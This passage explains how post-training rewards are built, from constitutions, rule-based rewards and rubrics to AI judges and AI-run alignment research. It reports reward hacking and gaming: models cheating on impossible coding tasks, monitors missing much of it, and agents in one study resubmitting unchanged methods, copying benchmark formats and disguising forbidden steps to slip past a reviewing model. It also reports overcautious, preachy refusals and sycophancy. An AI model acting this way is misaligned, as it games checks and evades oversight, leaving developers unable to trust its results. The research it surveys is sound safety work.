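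Feedback involves the same trade-off. When models could resubmit after a failure, their average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. Reinforcement learning also gives a model many attempts, so developers can't avoid the trade-off by allowing only one attempt.

Developers can also use a second model to detect cheating. AI monitors caught 86–89% of it in short programs but only 42–65% in the larger software projects, where suspicious changes are harder to tell from legitimate ones. If a developer withheld the reward whenever such a monitor flagged cheating, training would still reward at least a third of the cheating in large projects and would favor the kind the monitor misses.

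### From a constitution to a reward

Programs can't check whether a refusal is polite or whether advice is kind. Developers can instead write down what they want and have a model apply it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used 16 principles.

A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. Developers then have it criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and the rest works like ordinary RLHF.

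The method replaced human judgments of harm, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Developers can read the principles, argue about them and change one without hiring anyone to relabel the data. But training can over-optimize the learned reward. Some models that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became preachy or responded to nearly every harmful request by telling the user they were valued and cared for.

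OpenAI's rule-based rewards make the rules narrower. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues described the method in 2024. They split the desired behavior into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

helpfulness score + the sum of (weight × probability) over all statements

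Suppose an apology has a weight of 1 and a judgmental tone a weight of −2. If the grader gives a polite refusal a 0.9 probability of containing an apology and a 0.1 probability of sounding judgmental, the rules add 0.7 to its reward. If the probabilities for a lecture are 0.9 and 0.8, they subtract 0.7. The researchers fitted the real weights to examples of good and bad answers. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, their model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. The method suits refusals because developers can list what a good one contains, which would be much harder to do for a good essay.

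### When the rules conflict

Companies now publish longer documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents let outsiders tell intended behavior from mistakes, but they don't guarantee that training will make models follow them. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

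The rules also leave some cases undecided. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated several hundred thousand questions that forced models to choose between two legitimate values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave clearly different answers to more than 70,000 of the questions.

Some of that is to be expected, because the companies want different things. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more telling, because the researchers checked them all against the same Model Spec. On questions where these models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common as on other questions. One problem was the instruction to assume that users have good intentions, which can conflict with restrictions on dangerous information. A request for details about a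 poison could come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person, so the specification's writers have to decide which rule takes priority.

The five models also differed in age, size and other training, so the wording of the rules can't explain all of their disagreement. The three AI models that checked for violations agreed with one another only moderately. Still, if careful readers can't agree on whether an answer breaks a rule, a reward based on that rule will depend on which reading the judge adopts.

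Character training applies the same approach to personality. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how developers listed traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote messages that would bring out a trait, answered them in several ways and ranked its answers by how well they fit the trait. A reward model then learned from these rankings. No labeler chose between answers, but Anthropic's researchers picked the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behavior. Listing the traits usefully makes the developers' taste explicit, but the training still depends on that taste.

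### AI judges

An AI judge can also compare answers without detailed rules. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

The same study found that things that shouldn't matter affected GPT-4's judgments. When the researchers showed it two similar answers and swapped their order, it kept its choice only 65% of the time. They also padded answers by repeating the items of a list in new words. This fooled GPT-4 in 8.7% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and an early Claude in 91.3% each. GPT-4 seemed to favor its own answers somewhat more than people did, though the researchers had too little data to be sure.

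Those models are old, and developers can cancel out the effect of order by asking twice with the answers swapped. A judge's preference for longer answers or for its own is harder to correct, because longer answers are sometimes better and a strong model's answers often are too. AI judgments cost so little that developers can average many of them to reduce random errors. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as the higher scores that OpenAI's reward for a playful style gave to mentions of goblins.

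### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric breaks one overall judgment into several smaller ones. For each question, someone writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language, and take away 4 for an invented dosage. An answer that advises urgent care and asks about medication, but isn't in plain language and invents a dosage, gets 4 points out of 10.

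This shows developers why an answer scored badly and lets specialists contribute their knowledge. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations released in 2025, has 48,562 criteria that 262 doctors helped to write. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, also from 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their best model scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall rating. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and an AI judge, so the test resembled the training.

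Rubrics have their own loopholes. If most criteria award points for mentioning something, a long answer that mentions everything will score well, even if the reader can't find the important part. Criteria that subtract points help, but only with faults that the rubric's writer thought of. According to SemiAnalysis, people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models write them.

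Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't conflict with Gray Swan's test, in which the same model cheated least. Gray Swan looked for agents that tampered with scoring or crossed a boundary, and writing an answer to impress a grader involves neither.

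### Can AI do the tuning?

If tests and judges can supply the reward, AI agents might also design the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten faults that public benchmarks measure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. They then shared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

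The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising scores on some benchmarks while making no progress on another. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

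The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

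Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Luck therefore inflates the agents' result, as it can inflate the score of the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena. The comparison is better read as evidence that agents can try far more methods than people can, at a cost of about $4 an hour rather than $150.

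The researchers also confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the model that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the researchers suspect that an agent trying harder to avoid detection would be more difficult to catch.

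In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's work, because the unfinished version had already had some alignment training and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

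### Judging research without a score

All of this depended on benchmarks that the agents could use to check whether a method had worked. Safety research also involves questions that have no such score, like which risks from future models deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one of these judgments by asking models which of two research proposals was better.

Human experts found this hard too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

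The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and several otherwise strong models did no better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

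A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. People seem to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores, and might also show that some of the experts' confident choices were wrong, since nobody ran the proposed experiments.

The gap between 60% and 77% matters more when judgments build on one another. Suppose eight proposals compete in a three-round knockout, and the judge is equally accurate each time it compares the best proposal with a rival. A judge that is right 77% of the time will pick the best proposal in 46% of such contests. One that is right 60% of the time will do so in 22%, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random.

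Models also trail people at coming up with research ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people published in 2026. The models chose many of the same problems as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them close to the human work in presentation and furthest behind it in expected success. Proposals unlike anything people had published did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good ideas that people had missed.

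That gap between presentation and substance is dangerous if developers use AI judgments to decide whether a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers know something is wrong when a model fails a benchmark, but if everyone accepted a mistaken argument, they would train the next model with false confidence.

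### What people still decide

A typical post-training recipe of 2026 uses far fewer direct human choices than InstructGPT did. Programs score answers in mathematics and much of coding, AI judges apply rules about refusals, and the final model is trained to imitate specialist models. Even the preference stage often runs without human labelers. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o for much of the work of comparing responses.

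People now do more of their judging before training starts. SemiAnalysis reports that companies hire doctors, lawyers and financial specialists to design tasks, write model solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade answers. In January 2026 it estimated that the annual revenue of Surge, which supplies such experts, was close to $1 billion. A financial specialist who decides what a good report must contain is expressing a preference, even if a program later applies it thousands of times.

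Direct comparisons are still important for qualities that nobody can define adequately with a rule, such as tone, humor, style and overall usefulness. They are also still a common way to test finished models. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between a model's work and another expert's on tasks such as preparing a tax return or a slide presentation. GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71% of these comparisons, but as with any preference data, it is uncertain how much taste and length affected the result.

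People also choose what to measure and how much each reward should count. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) favors handing measurable safety work to AI but accepts that human researchers still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing. A program can check whether a model solved a problem, and a rubric can be used to judge whether its answer was considerate, but neither can determine how much correctness a developer should give up for a warmer tone.
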